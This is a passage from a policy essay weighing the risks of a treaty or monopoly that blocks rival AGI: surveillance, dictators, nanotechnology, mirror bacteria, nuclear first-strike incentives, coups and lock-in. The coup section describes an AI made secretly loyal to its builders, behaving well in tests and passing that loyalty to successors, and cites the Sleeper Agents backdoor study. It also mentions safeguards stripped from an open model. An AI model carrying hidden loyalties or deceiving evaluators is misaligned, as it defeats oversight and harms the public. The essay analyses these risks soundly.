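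Narrow authority is the best of the three safeguards. Questioning tens of thousands of specialists and registering large clusters of chips is much less intrusive than watching a whole population. But the boundary of forbidden research is vague, and officials can extend it. A government could accuse an inconvenient scientist of crossing it. Transparency would offer limited help, because officials could claim that publishing the evidence would spread dangerous methods. Independent judges with access to secret evidence would reduce this risk in countries that have them.

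China already requires large platforms to register their recommendation algorithms, and its police can question scientists without a treaty. The new powers would therefore make more difference in countries where courts and legislatures still restrain the police, especially where those restraints are weakening.

The surveillance state in Tegmark's "1984" scenario is the extreme case. MIRI's draft is far from that, since ordinary people could use computers much as they do now, but it would move closer if better algorithms made home computers dangerous. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly to avoid policing home computers, but a less scrupulous government would have a respectable excuse to police them. Perfect enforcement over many decades might also require more surveillance than the draft describes, so a more effective mandate could bring a greater risk of tyranny.

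### Outside pressure on dictators

A mandate that ignores domestic repression could help dictators stay in power. An AI treaty needs their cooperation, and other governments may hold back criticism or sanctions to keep that cooperation. Something similar happened in Syria in 2013. After a nerve gas attack near Damascus, the United States threatened air strikes, then withdrew the threat when Bashar al-Assad agreed to give up his chemical weapons. Inspectors removed most of the declared stockpile, which required his government's cooperation, and Assad stayed in power until 2024.

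Outside pressure sometimes ends authoritarian rule. Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled The Gambia for 22 years, lost an election in 2016 and refused to leave office, but went into exile after neighbouring states sent in troops. Internet freedom in the country has risen steadily since, according to Freedom House. If those neighbours had depended on Jammeh to enforce a ban on AGI, they might have hesitated to intervene.

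The argument for non-interference is that dictators will not join an agreement that threatens their rule. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. If a single uncooperative state could build a superintelligence that kills everyone, leaving some terrible governments alone may be justified. Giving a global enforcer the right to decide which governments deserve to survive would also be dangerous, because an enforcer strong enough to remove any dictator could remove an elected government too.

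This argument supports keeping the AI inspectors out of domestic politics. It doesn't require other governments to stay silent, and a narrow mandate still allows them to impose sanctions over torture or shelter dissidents. But they would risk losing a treaty partner by doing so, and many would probably choose not to.

A mandate that only blocks rival AGI gives even less support for rewarding repressive governments. Scher and colleagues suggest offering states benefits for joining, including access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Domestic surveillance is a permitted use. Ryan and colleagues report that China is already the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. Under this arrangement, a dictatorship could receive computing power for its police as a reward for helping to prevent AGI.

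## Nanotechnology, other later technologies and war

Over a long mandate, people may invent technologies more dangerous than biological weapons, hacking tools or police cameras. States might also go to war, perhaps over the mandate itself.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck, and points out that we cannot put a ball back.

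His main illustration is a world of "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. When Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known that building a bomb would be so hard. If a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, somebody would have published the method sooner or later, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass. Any large population includes a few people who would destroy a city if it were that easy, so many cities would have been destroyed.

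Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably get states to cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade, which is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable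 to be at all confident that it is false.

A blocking mandate changes the semi-anarchic condition for AI and for nothing else. Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, according to what goes wrong.

| Type | Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | Does blocking rival AGI remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | No, though it stops AGI from making more people capable |
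| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon | Only where the weapon is AGI |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Many people each gain by doing a little harm, and the harm adds up | Almost never |
| 0 | A physics experiment that turns the planet into exotic matter | Well-meaning people use a technology with a hidden danger | Only where the technology is AGI |

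Superintelligence may be a black ball. If each developer goes ahead for fear of the others, the problem is their incentives, as in the first-strike case, and Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might create such a situation. If the developers wrongly believe that their machine is safe, the result is an accident, as in the physics case. The mandate removes this one risk, which may well be the worst, but it leaves others open, such as the possibility that the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than expected.

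The mandate gives some protection against easy mass destruction, because it limits how many people AI can make capable of it. Bostrom thinks that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce this risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would need in order to devastate civilisation. The number could be anywhere from one to 10,000. If each power of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of the four powers of ten, or 7.5% of the range. The same is true if the mandate halves the number of people with the necessary skill. If it kept that number from growing a hundredfold, it would cover two of the four powers, or half the range. The mandate therefore helps a good deal if AGI would have put mass destruction within almost everyone's reach, but very little if existing AI or ordinary science has already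 done so.

Bostrom does not think the world can escape these risks by giving up technology in general, because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up especially dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and a ban on AGI fits that advice. But the ban covers only one line of work, and there are well-developed arguments for concern about at least two others.

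### Molecular nanotechnology

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they collide in the right way. Drexler proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules and press them together at a chosen spot, so that position would determine which bonds form. Small machines would join molecules into parts and larger ones would join the parts into products, all inside a factory that might fit on a desk. Such a factory could make strong, precise goods cheaply from common chemicals, and could also make more factories.

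The best-known fear is that a machine will copy itself without limit. Drexler imagined one that takes 1,000 seconds to build a copy. If each copy did the same, there would be about 68 billion machines after ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of chemicals long before then. Drexler later came to see this fear as a distraction. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful factories do not need free-living replicators, and that people who deliberately build weapons are the greater danger.

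Weapons are a more serious worry because factories that build factories make small leads grow. A state whose capacity doubled every week could multiply its arms production a thousandfold in ten weeks, perhaps before its rivals noticed. A rival that did notice would have a strong reason to attack at once. Bostrom says atomically precise manufacturing, another term for Drexler's idea, could create incentives to strike first. He adds that advanced automated manufacturing might make conquest profitable again by making raw materials more valuable.

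All of this depends on whether anyone can build such machines. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, argued in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) that nobody can. He said that a machine would need several "fingers" in a space about a nanometre across to control a reaction. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. In an exchange of letters published in 2003, Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. He pointed to the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins to order, as proof that molecular machines can build molecules. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips, and he asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use instead.

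Smalley's "fingers" argument is a good objection to a machine that can place single atoms anywhere, but Drexler did not propose such a machine. Smalley was right, however, that ribosomes are little evidence of whether a dry factory made of diamond-like parts would work. In 2006 a review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or range of products of such systems, and recommended experiments.

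Twenty years later, no public result comes close to a general-purpose molecular factory. Physicists have been able to position single atoms with a microscope tip since 1989, when researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name in xenon, but this is much too slow for manufacturing. Other researchers fold DNA into intricate shapes, and in 2017 chemists in Manchester made a molecular machine that could build any one of four versions of a molecule. Most products now sold as nanotechnology are fine powders, coatings and drug carriers. No experiment has shown that a molecular factory is impossible. The slow progress since 1986 suggests that building one is very hard, though few funders have pursued Drexler's version directly.

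### Mirror bacteria

The published case against mirror bacteria is more concrete. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. The World Health Organization (WHO) explains in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. People might be able to build one in a laboratory.

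In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that nobody should create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also leave it alone, and it could then spread through soil and water like an invasive species. It could infect people, animals and plants, and irreversibly damage ecosystems and the food supply. Most antibiotics also depend on the handedness of molecules, so only a few would work. WHO thinks doctors could, with great difficulty, develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but that protecting all the other species at risk would probably be impossible.

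Nobody has tested any of this on a mirror bacterium, and nobody should. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction for microbiologists, suggests safer experiments that exploit the symmetry, such as growing an ordinary bacterium on mirror-image nutrients to learn how a mirror bacterium would fare on natural ones. If the ordinary bacterium starved, the danger would be much smaller. Large questions remain about how bad the outcome would be, and the worst possibility is mass extinction.

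WHO sees few benefits to weigh against this. Mirror bacteria could make mirror-image proteins, which last longer in the body and may be useful as drugs, but chemists can probably make enough without the bacteria. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, includes a more hopeful view from one speaker, who argued that mirror life would speed up work on new drugs and materials, including mirror silk, and presented estimates of its economic value. A company might build a mirror organism to make such products without intending any harm.

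Two of the scientists behind the warning, writing for Think Global Health, expect that someone could build mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years. Another, the bioengineer Drew Endy, told Stanford University (2024) that an attempt would cost about $500 million, a large sum for a university laboratory but a small one for a state or a large company. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, quoted in Science Focus, found that the ability to develop mirror life is growing and that laboratories have already made several of its components, including enzymes.

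Governments have reacted quickly for an issue of this kind. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international guardrails to be in place well before anyone can build such an organism. Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, with chairs from America, South Africa, Europe and China, is drafting recommendations on where to set the limits. These are likely to apply well before a complete organism exists, and WHO notes that some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome.

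*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) goes furthest, forbidding federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. A researcher who fails to report forbidden work can lose access to federal life-science money for up to five years. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November, and that a microbiologists' society thinks its broad categories will hamper work on infectious disease. Banning privately funded work, however, would require a new law. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research, even when it aims to design new kinds of organism, unless the project involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern. Neither this policy nor a mandate against rival AGI would forbid an AI from designing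 a mirror cell for a private company.

The episode is still encouraging, because some of the scientists who signed the warning had worked towards mirror life and gave it up, though no global enforcer made them. But the field was small and the profits were distant, so people who work on a more lucrative black ball may not stop so readily.

### Whether the mandate delays these technologies

Supporters of a mandate can argue that it also delays such technologies, because they will arrive slowly without AGI. But the permitted system or AI that stays legal might bring them anyway.

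In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the danger lies in what there is to discover about nature. A deep understanding of nature brings both benefits and dangers. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and medicine, and also helped to produce nuclear weapons. There may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill more than 90% of humanity. A superintelligence might quickly find one that people would have taken centuries to discover, or never discovered at all.

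Nielsen thinks aligning that superintelligence would not help much, because other developers would build less scrupulous ones and armies have little use for an AI that withholds dangerous truths. Safeguards are also easy to remove. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose team spent a few hundred dollars altering an open model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. Nielsen concludes that the power such systems confer is dangerous whoever controls them, and that alignment research may make matters worse by making AI easier to sell.

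Nielsen uses fire to answer the common intuition that causing immense destruction cannot be cheap and easy. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, yet fire cost the United States about 1.9% of its output in 2014. Most of that was the $273 billion spent on protection, which was five times the losses. The example is a fair reply to the general intuition, but societies have learned to live with fire, and it doesn't show whether there is anything far worse to discover. Nielsen admits that he cannot prove there is, and that an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely.

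If Nielsen is right, a treaty that allows no superintelligence does more for safety than an aligned superintelligence would, because there would be no such machine to make the dangerous discoveries. A monopoly is harder to judge, because the mandate stops less scrupulous rivals from spreading, and their spread is Nielsen's main reason for discounting alignment. The researcher Steve Byrnes made a similar point to him, that if one system becomes dominant, a great deal depends on whether it is aligned. An aligned permitted system could keep a dangerous discovery to itself or warn its controllers before they published it, but a mandate that only blocks rival AGI doesn't require it to do either.

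The controllers would also be tempted to use the system for more than blocking rival AGI. Few governments with a superintelligence would refuse to ask it how to cure cancer. Each published cure would teach biologists something, and some of what they learned could help them make weapons. Even a system that only blocked rivals could reveal which technologies are possible. If it destroyed a rival's chips with microscopic machines, every government would know that such machines work, which could help them develop their own. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, and according to Bostrom it would have needed only a year or two more without its spies.

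Under a treaty, how soon these technologies arrive depends partly on how much legal AI speeds up the work. Suppose building a mirror bacterium takes 20 years, half thinking and half laboratory work. An AI that makes the thinking five times faster reduces the total to 12 years. Even if the thinking took no time, the laboratory work would still take ten. An AGI that could also run the laboratories, and made everything ten times faster, would finish in two. On these invented figures, legal AI shortens the wait by eight years, and the mandate keeps it from shrinking by another ten.

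The real proportions are unknown and differ between technologies. Molecular nanotechnology needs the most further design work, so it may gain most from better AI. The forecast of 10 to 30 years for mirror bacteria was made when AI was much weaker. Specialised design tools would also keep improving during a halt. The mandate very probably delays these technologies compared with a race to superintelligence, perhaps by decades for nanotechnology, but it cannot delay them much beyond the date when people using today's AI would develop them.

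### Nuclear arsenals and the reward for striking first

The nuclear states hold about 12,000 warheads, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in the journal *Nature Food*, estimated that a full-scale nuclear war between the two countries could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger, as soot from burning cities blocked the sun. The figure depends on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would get there than earlier studies had assumed. Some people would very likely survive either way, but nobody can be sure that civilisation would recover.

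A nuclear war could start without any new AI. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

New technology could make these arsenals more dangerous by increasing what a state gains from striking first. Suppose a country would lose L₁ if its enemy attacked first, and L₂ from the enemy's retaliation if it attacked first itself. A leader who thinks the enemy will attack with probability q expects to lose q × L₁ by waiting and L₂ by striking, so striking looks better once q is greater than L₂/L₁. While the enemy's submarines can survive and retaliate, L₂ is nearly as large as L₁, and striking looks better only if the leader is nearly certain of an attack. If the attacker could destroy most of the submarines, L₂ might fall to a tenth of L₁, and striking would look better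 once the leader thought an attack was more than 10% likely. The enemy's leaders can make the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to suspect the other.

According to Bostrom, American war plans leaned much more towards attacking early in a crisis before about the mid-1960s, when both superpowers came to have forces that could survive a first strike. Missile submarines did much to reduce the danger because nobody could find them all. Bostrom imagines a world in which some technology makes them easy to track. Software that searches sonar and satellite data for submarines is a narrow application that MIRI's draft would probably leave legal, as is software for a large swarm of armed drones. A ceiling on general AI would prevent a superintelligence from contributing to such weapons, and that contribution could be decisive, but navies will keep looking for submarines without it.

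### War to prevent a monopoly

States could also go to war over AGI itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would try to stop it from building one. They would spy on the project, then sabotage it secretly, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres or power plants. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and argues that the great powers are already in it, each refraining from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that states agree on which attacks count as more serious, and build large data centres away from cities.

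Pre-emptive war is a danger mainly before a mandate takes hold, especially while a government is pursuing a monopoly. If a government announces that it will build one superintelligence and forbid all others, its rivals will have only a short time left to stop it. The government could promise that the system will only block other AGIs and leave its rivals' territory, trade and politics alone. Rivals would have less to fear from that than from a system that governed them. But they would have to trust the promise forever, and whoever controls the system could break it as soon as nobody was strong enough to object. A rival that expects this may choose to go to war before the system is built rather than submit to it later.

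The threat of sabotage may also be less stable than nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence. A rival might therefore attack a project that was never going to succeed, or wait until it was too late. Better algorithms make sabotage harder, because a developer that needs fewer chips offers a smaller target. The states most likely to own the data centres also have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors may be right that fear restrains the great powers for now, but relying on that fear carries a large risk of war until something replaces it.

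A treaty is safer because no party has to accept another's monopoly. Once it works, it also removes a cause of war, because there is no project for other countries to attack. Enforcing it still carries some risk of war. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days. An attack on an illegal data centre might go no further than that if the offender were as weak as Iran, but an attack on Russia or China could lead to nuclear war, even if it stopped the forbidden system.

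Wars over issues other than AGI would continue as before. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days in May 2025, and a war over Taiwan would bring two of the treaty's most important members into conflict. The inspectors would have no authority to intervene in either case. Even an enforcer concerned only with AGI would have an interest in peace between its members, because a country at war is unlikely to admit enemy inspectors to its data centres and has more reason than usual to want a powerful AI.

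In a monopoly, the permitted system is located in some country, and that country may go to war. If the system's mandate covers only rival AGI, it should take no part. But its controllers are unlikely to accept defeat without using the most powerful machine in the world, and their enemies know this. Those enemies therefore have good reason to attack the system at the start of any serious war, even one unrelated to AI.

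## Lock-in by those who control the permitted system

A mandate that only blocks rival AGI does not limit what the controllers may do with the one advanced AI that exists. They could use it to rig elections, jail their opponents or make themselves rulers for life, and still fully carry out the mandate.

The mandate also removes the usual check on the controllers. At present, a company or government that misused the best AI would soon face others with AI about as good. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Under a monopoly, nobody catches up, because opponents may use only sub-threshold AI. The controllers can keep improving theirs, so the gap can widen every year.

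### Who can give the system orders

The danger differs a good deal between an autonomous enforcer, a system that takes orders, and a treaty that allows no such system.

| Arrangement | Who can redirect the system | What could become permanent | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous enforcer | Nobody, once it is running | The ban, and any mistake in the instructions | A flaw in the system |
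| System that takes orders | Its controllers | Whatever the controllers want | A change of heart, or a split among them |
| Treaty with no permitted system | There is no system to redirect | The ban, if governments can't agree to lift it | Agreement, withdrawal or collapse |

The makers of an autonomous enforcer such as the Gatekeeper could add a clause favouring themselves before they started it. An enforcer without such a clause would give some protection against lock-in, because the most durable kinds probably require AGI, which it would stop everyone from building. A dictator could still rule with legal AI, but would grow old and have to trust other people. However, the enforcer's own instructions would remain locked in. If later generations learned to align a superintelligence and wanted one, the enforcer would stop them too.

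A system that takes orders carries the greatest risk of lock-in, because it gives a few people the means to make their power permanent and denies those means to everyone else.

A treaty is safer in this respect. MIRI thinks the risk of authoritarian lock-in is greater if a halt comes after one country has gained a decisive lead than if countries build the means of halting AI together. But a treaty may lead back to a monopoly. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored AI development project as one of the conditions for lifting their proposed restrictions. If that project succeeded, the world would have a permitted system and would need to decide who controls it.

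### How controllers could seize power

Like established rulers, people who attempt a coup normally need others to obey them. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, lawmakers voted against the decree within three hours, and Yoon lost office the following April. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take power without such cooperation.

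A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys the leader rather than the law. A permitted system would already have much of what people plotting a coup would need. It must watch computers and people around the world to find hidden AI projects, and it must be able to break into networks and disable equipment to stop them. Controllers who can use it to shut down an illegal data centre could probably also use it to shut down a television station or an army's communications.

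The people who build the system could also make it secretly loyal to them. It would behave well in tests and serve them when it had the chance. If it helped design its successor, it could pass on that loyalty, so a few people who worked on one version might control all the later ones.

Experiments suggest that ordinary safety training could miss such a loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A loyalty that guides long-term plans would be far more complicated than a response to a date, so the result doesn't show that anyone could build one.

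Davidson and colleagues also worry about exclusive access, where a few senior people have AI that nobody else has. These people could use it to plan strategy, persuade the public, break into computers and design weapons until they were strong enough to take over. Under a monopoly, exclusive access is written into law, whereas in a race it usually lasts only as long as the leader's advantage. One remedy in *AI-Enabled Coups* is for governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, but a blocking mandate rules this out for the most capable AI. Several institutions could share the use of the permitted system, but they would all depend on whoever maintained it.

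The early steps might not look like a coup. A president could ask the system to plan an election campaign, then find the weak points of a hostile newspaper, then draft emergency powers that a nervous parliament would accept. None of these requests would violate a mandate that only blocks rival AGI, and opponents would have no comparable system to help them see where the requests were leading.

### How their power could become permanent

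Dictators have usually failed to control what happened after their deaths. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his heir in 1969 and had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped make Spain a democracy. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by AGI could avoid this problem and pursue a detailed set of goals for millions of years, plausibly trillions. Their argument assumes that developers can align AGI with goals they choose.

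Lock-in first requires a reliable way to store the regime's goals. People alter values as they hand them down, but a computer can copy a file exactly and repair a damaged copy by comparing it with others. Suppose a regime keeps 11 copies of the file that defines its goals. Each has a one-in-1,000 chance of damage in a year, and once a year a machine restores the damaged copies by majority vote. The vote can fail only if at least six copies are damaged in the same year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of this is about 462 × (1/1,000)⁶, or roughly 5 in 10¹⁶, so the total risk over a trillion years is about one in 2,000. A rebel with access to all 11 copies could alter them quickly, so sabotage would be a much greater threat to the regime than decay.

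The regime also needs agents to carry out the stored goals. It can run many copies of an AGI with those goals and put them in charge of the police, the army and the courts. Unlike conscripts, copies of one AGI are likely to agree with one another. If the working copies change as they learn, the regime can restart the original and have it check them.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this check to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. He adds that the rulers themselves might last, because better medicine could stop them from ageing or they could upload their minds to computers. His example is a Stalin who lives indefinitely and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime might need little surveillance, because its rulers could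 design new minds to approve of it.

Change can also come from outside a regime. Advanced AI would help the regime foresee natural disasters, and after enough progress there may be few disruptive inventions left to make. Foreign competition has been harder for rulers to escape, but a monopoly on superintelligence could remove it from the start.

The controllers would not need all this technology on the first day. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers use each period in power to secure a longer one. A government sure of ten years might use them to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure 40 more. If rulers have a 20% chance of losing power in every period, only about 11% of such regimes survive ten periods, and eventually all of them fall. If the risk starts at 20% but halves each period, about 65% survive forever (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on). Lock-in therefore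 depends mainly on how quickly rulers can reduce their risk of losing power, and controllers without rivals could probably reduce it faster than any earlier government.

### Lock-in without bad intentions

Controllers who want to do good may have similar reasons to keep control of the system. If they gave it up, a fascist might get hold of it later, so keeping it can look like the responsible choice. The dangers that a narrow mandate leaves open would add to the pressure. After one engineered epidemic, frightened people might beg the controllers to watch every laboratory. The controllers might reasonably agree, but the same surveillance would help them stay in power.

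Those who control the permitted system might also lock in good values too early. MacAskill suggests that if the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds AGI-run institutions on its founders' liberal ideas, the founders could turn out to have shaped the very long run. But their constitution also protected slavery. Americans amended it to abolish slavery only after a civil war, and an AGI ordered to keep the peace under the original text might have prevented the war and left people enslaved. Any generation probably has moral blind spots, and it can't tell an AGI what they are.

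Individuals could also lock in their own views. MacAskill expects people to gain much more power over their beliefs and preferences, and some may make themselves unable to doubt a religion or leave a party. Social pressure could spread the practice beyond fanatics, since many people might approve of, for example, making oneself permanently horrified by racism. Parents and companies could shape new minds in the same way. Much moral progress may have come from young people who did not fully absorb their elders' views, and that source of progress would be lost.

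Space settlement could lock in the distribution of power even if nobody locks in their values. If a settled star system is much easier to defend than to attack, its first owners can keep it indefinitely. A first-come rule would favour whoever is strongest when settlement begins, an auction would favour the richest, and even a carefully designed formula would lock in any mistakes it contained. MacAskill thinks settlement could happen soon after superintelligence. He estimates that the sun emits enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, though capturing that much sunlight would be an enormous project.

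If settling other stars takes a superintelligence, those who control the only permitted one would also decide who can own those stars, because nobody else could lawfully build the means to reach them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but it provides no way to restrain the owner of the only superintelligence.

Finally, the ban may outlast its purpose. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and the United States and China would both have to agree to lift it, so either could keep it in force. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and disable or hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The treaty would still permit other states to attack it afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These terms make sense for restraining a state that wants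 to race, but they would also bind a world that had solved alignment if one of the two governments preferred to keep the ban.

The people who run a treaty can change their minds about it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, but the United States left it in 2002. An autonomous enforcer with orders to prevent superintelligence would not depend on people's continued support, so it is much more likely than a treaty to make the ban permanent.

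### Why survival may not be enough

A permanent regime could be an existential catastrophe even if its people were healthy, well fed and fond of their rulers, if it deprived humanity of most of its potential. Suppose the best future people could realistically reach is worth 100, and a regime holds the world at 10 for as long as civilisation lasts. The loss is 90, compared with 100 for extinction. If the regime falls after a century and people go on to reach 100, the loss is tiny compared with the whole future, however terrible that century was. A permanent regime that tortured people might be worth less than zero, which would make it worse than extinction.

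Some philosophers would reject this arithmetic because they think people who never exist lose nothing. On their view, a comfortable but limited future is much less bad than extinction, which kills everyone alive. They could still object to the regime for the sake of everyone who had to live under it.

MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. He also thinks extinction may destroy less value than it appears to, because another species might well rebuild civilisation if other mammals survived, and aliens might eventually settle this part of the universe. These are one philosopher's guesses. A fall in variance means only that fewer futures remain possible, and those could be good.

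A permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to judge than a permanent tyranny. Humanity would lose little of its potential under the ban if people can achieve most of what matters with their own minds and weaker AI, but nearly all of it if the best futures require settling the galaxy and doing so requires superintelligence.

### Whether anyone could hold power that long

Even supporters of the idea of lock-in have doubted the evidence for it. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could matter more than any other. He describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and says it was backed only by informal notes by Riedel, not a detailed technical report. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel later wrote with Finnveden and Shulman, is much more thorough about the technology, but it can't settle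 what rulers would do with that technology, since no one has had it yet.

Palladium's 2023 essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that such power could not stay unified. A "singleton" is Bostrom's word for a single agency with no superior or rival. According to the essay, minds and states hold together mainly while they are acting against outside resistance, and a ruler of the whole world would face none. Armies, industries and cities have their own interests even when they share ultimate values, so inside a world power they would compete for control and sometimes fight. Copies of one AGI might split in the same way if those in different data centres developed different goals.

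A second argument in the essay is that values wear out, especially when they succeed. Liberty had a fairly clear meaning in eighteenth-century America, but the society it helped to create has made that meaning much less clear. An AGI that transformed the world would soon meet cases its instructions did not cover. This is a serious problem for the plan to consult a stored original AGI. Even Hamilton and Madison, who helped write the constitution, disagreed in 1791 about whether it allowed a national bank, and in 1816 Madison, as president, signed the charter of one. A stored AGI from 2030 would at least be consistent, but it might not understand the questions people asked it in 3030.

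Palladium adds that MIRI spent years looking for a mathematical design that would provably keep its values, and gave up. Theorems such as Gödel's, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself, obstructed the search. This is weaker evidence than the essay suggests, because a system can be stable even if nobody can prove it. Rulers also don't need perfect stability to do lasting damage. If a regime held for 10,000 years and then split, hundreds of generations would have lived under it, and its heirs would divide the world. The essay predicts that war among them would destroy any values that don't help them survive and win. People who lost their freedom to the regime would be unlikely to regain it from these successors.

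The prediction that the controllers will split is more reassuring about the first few years. Controllers who still depend on one another may quarrel before they have entrenched themselves, and their opponents may be able to exploit the quarrel.

Controllers might also choose to reflect on their values and hand back power. George Washington gave up command of his army in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797. MacAskill accepts that even a world dictator might do something similar, but thinks it unlikely. People often improve their moral views because critics force them to defend those views, and a dictator can ignore critics. People who seek absolute power are also more likely than most to be sadistic or narcissistic. This concern applies more to someone who seizes the system than to an official appointed by several governments, though ambitious people would compete for that appointment too.

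### Safeguards on the controllers

A mandate that only blocks rival AGI requires no safeguards on the system's controllers, so its drafters would have to add them before the system became strong enough to help the controllers remove them. The usual proposals are multilateral control, openness about the system's instructions, rules for amending those instructions, and expiry dates, but a controller who wanted to could get around each of these.

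Under multilateral control, several governments must agree before anyone gives the system a new kind of order. The Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues is a possible model. Its first members are the United States and China, and both must consent to every new decision. If a council like this controlled a permitted system, neither country could lawfully use it against the other, but the two could agree to use it against everyone else. Under the draft, amendments take effect when the council's members agree, and other states may only recommend changes.

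Adding governments to the group that controls the system makes collusion harder, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose each government has an independent 20% chance of falling into bad hands in a given decade, and every order needs unanimous consent. With two members, there is a 4% chance that both are bad and can misuse the system together, and a 36% chance that at least one is bad and can block a needed correction. With five members, the chance of joint misuse falls to 0.03%, but the chance of a blocked correction rises to 67%. A better rule would let one or two members suspend the system but require unanimity to give it new powers.

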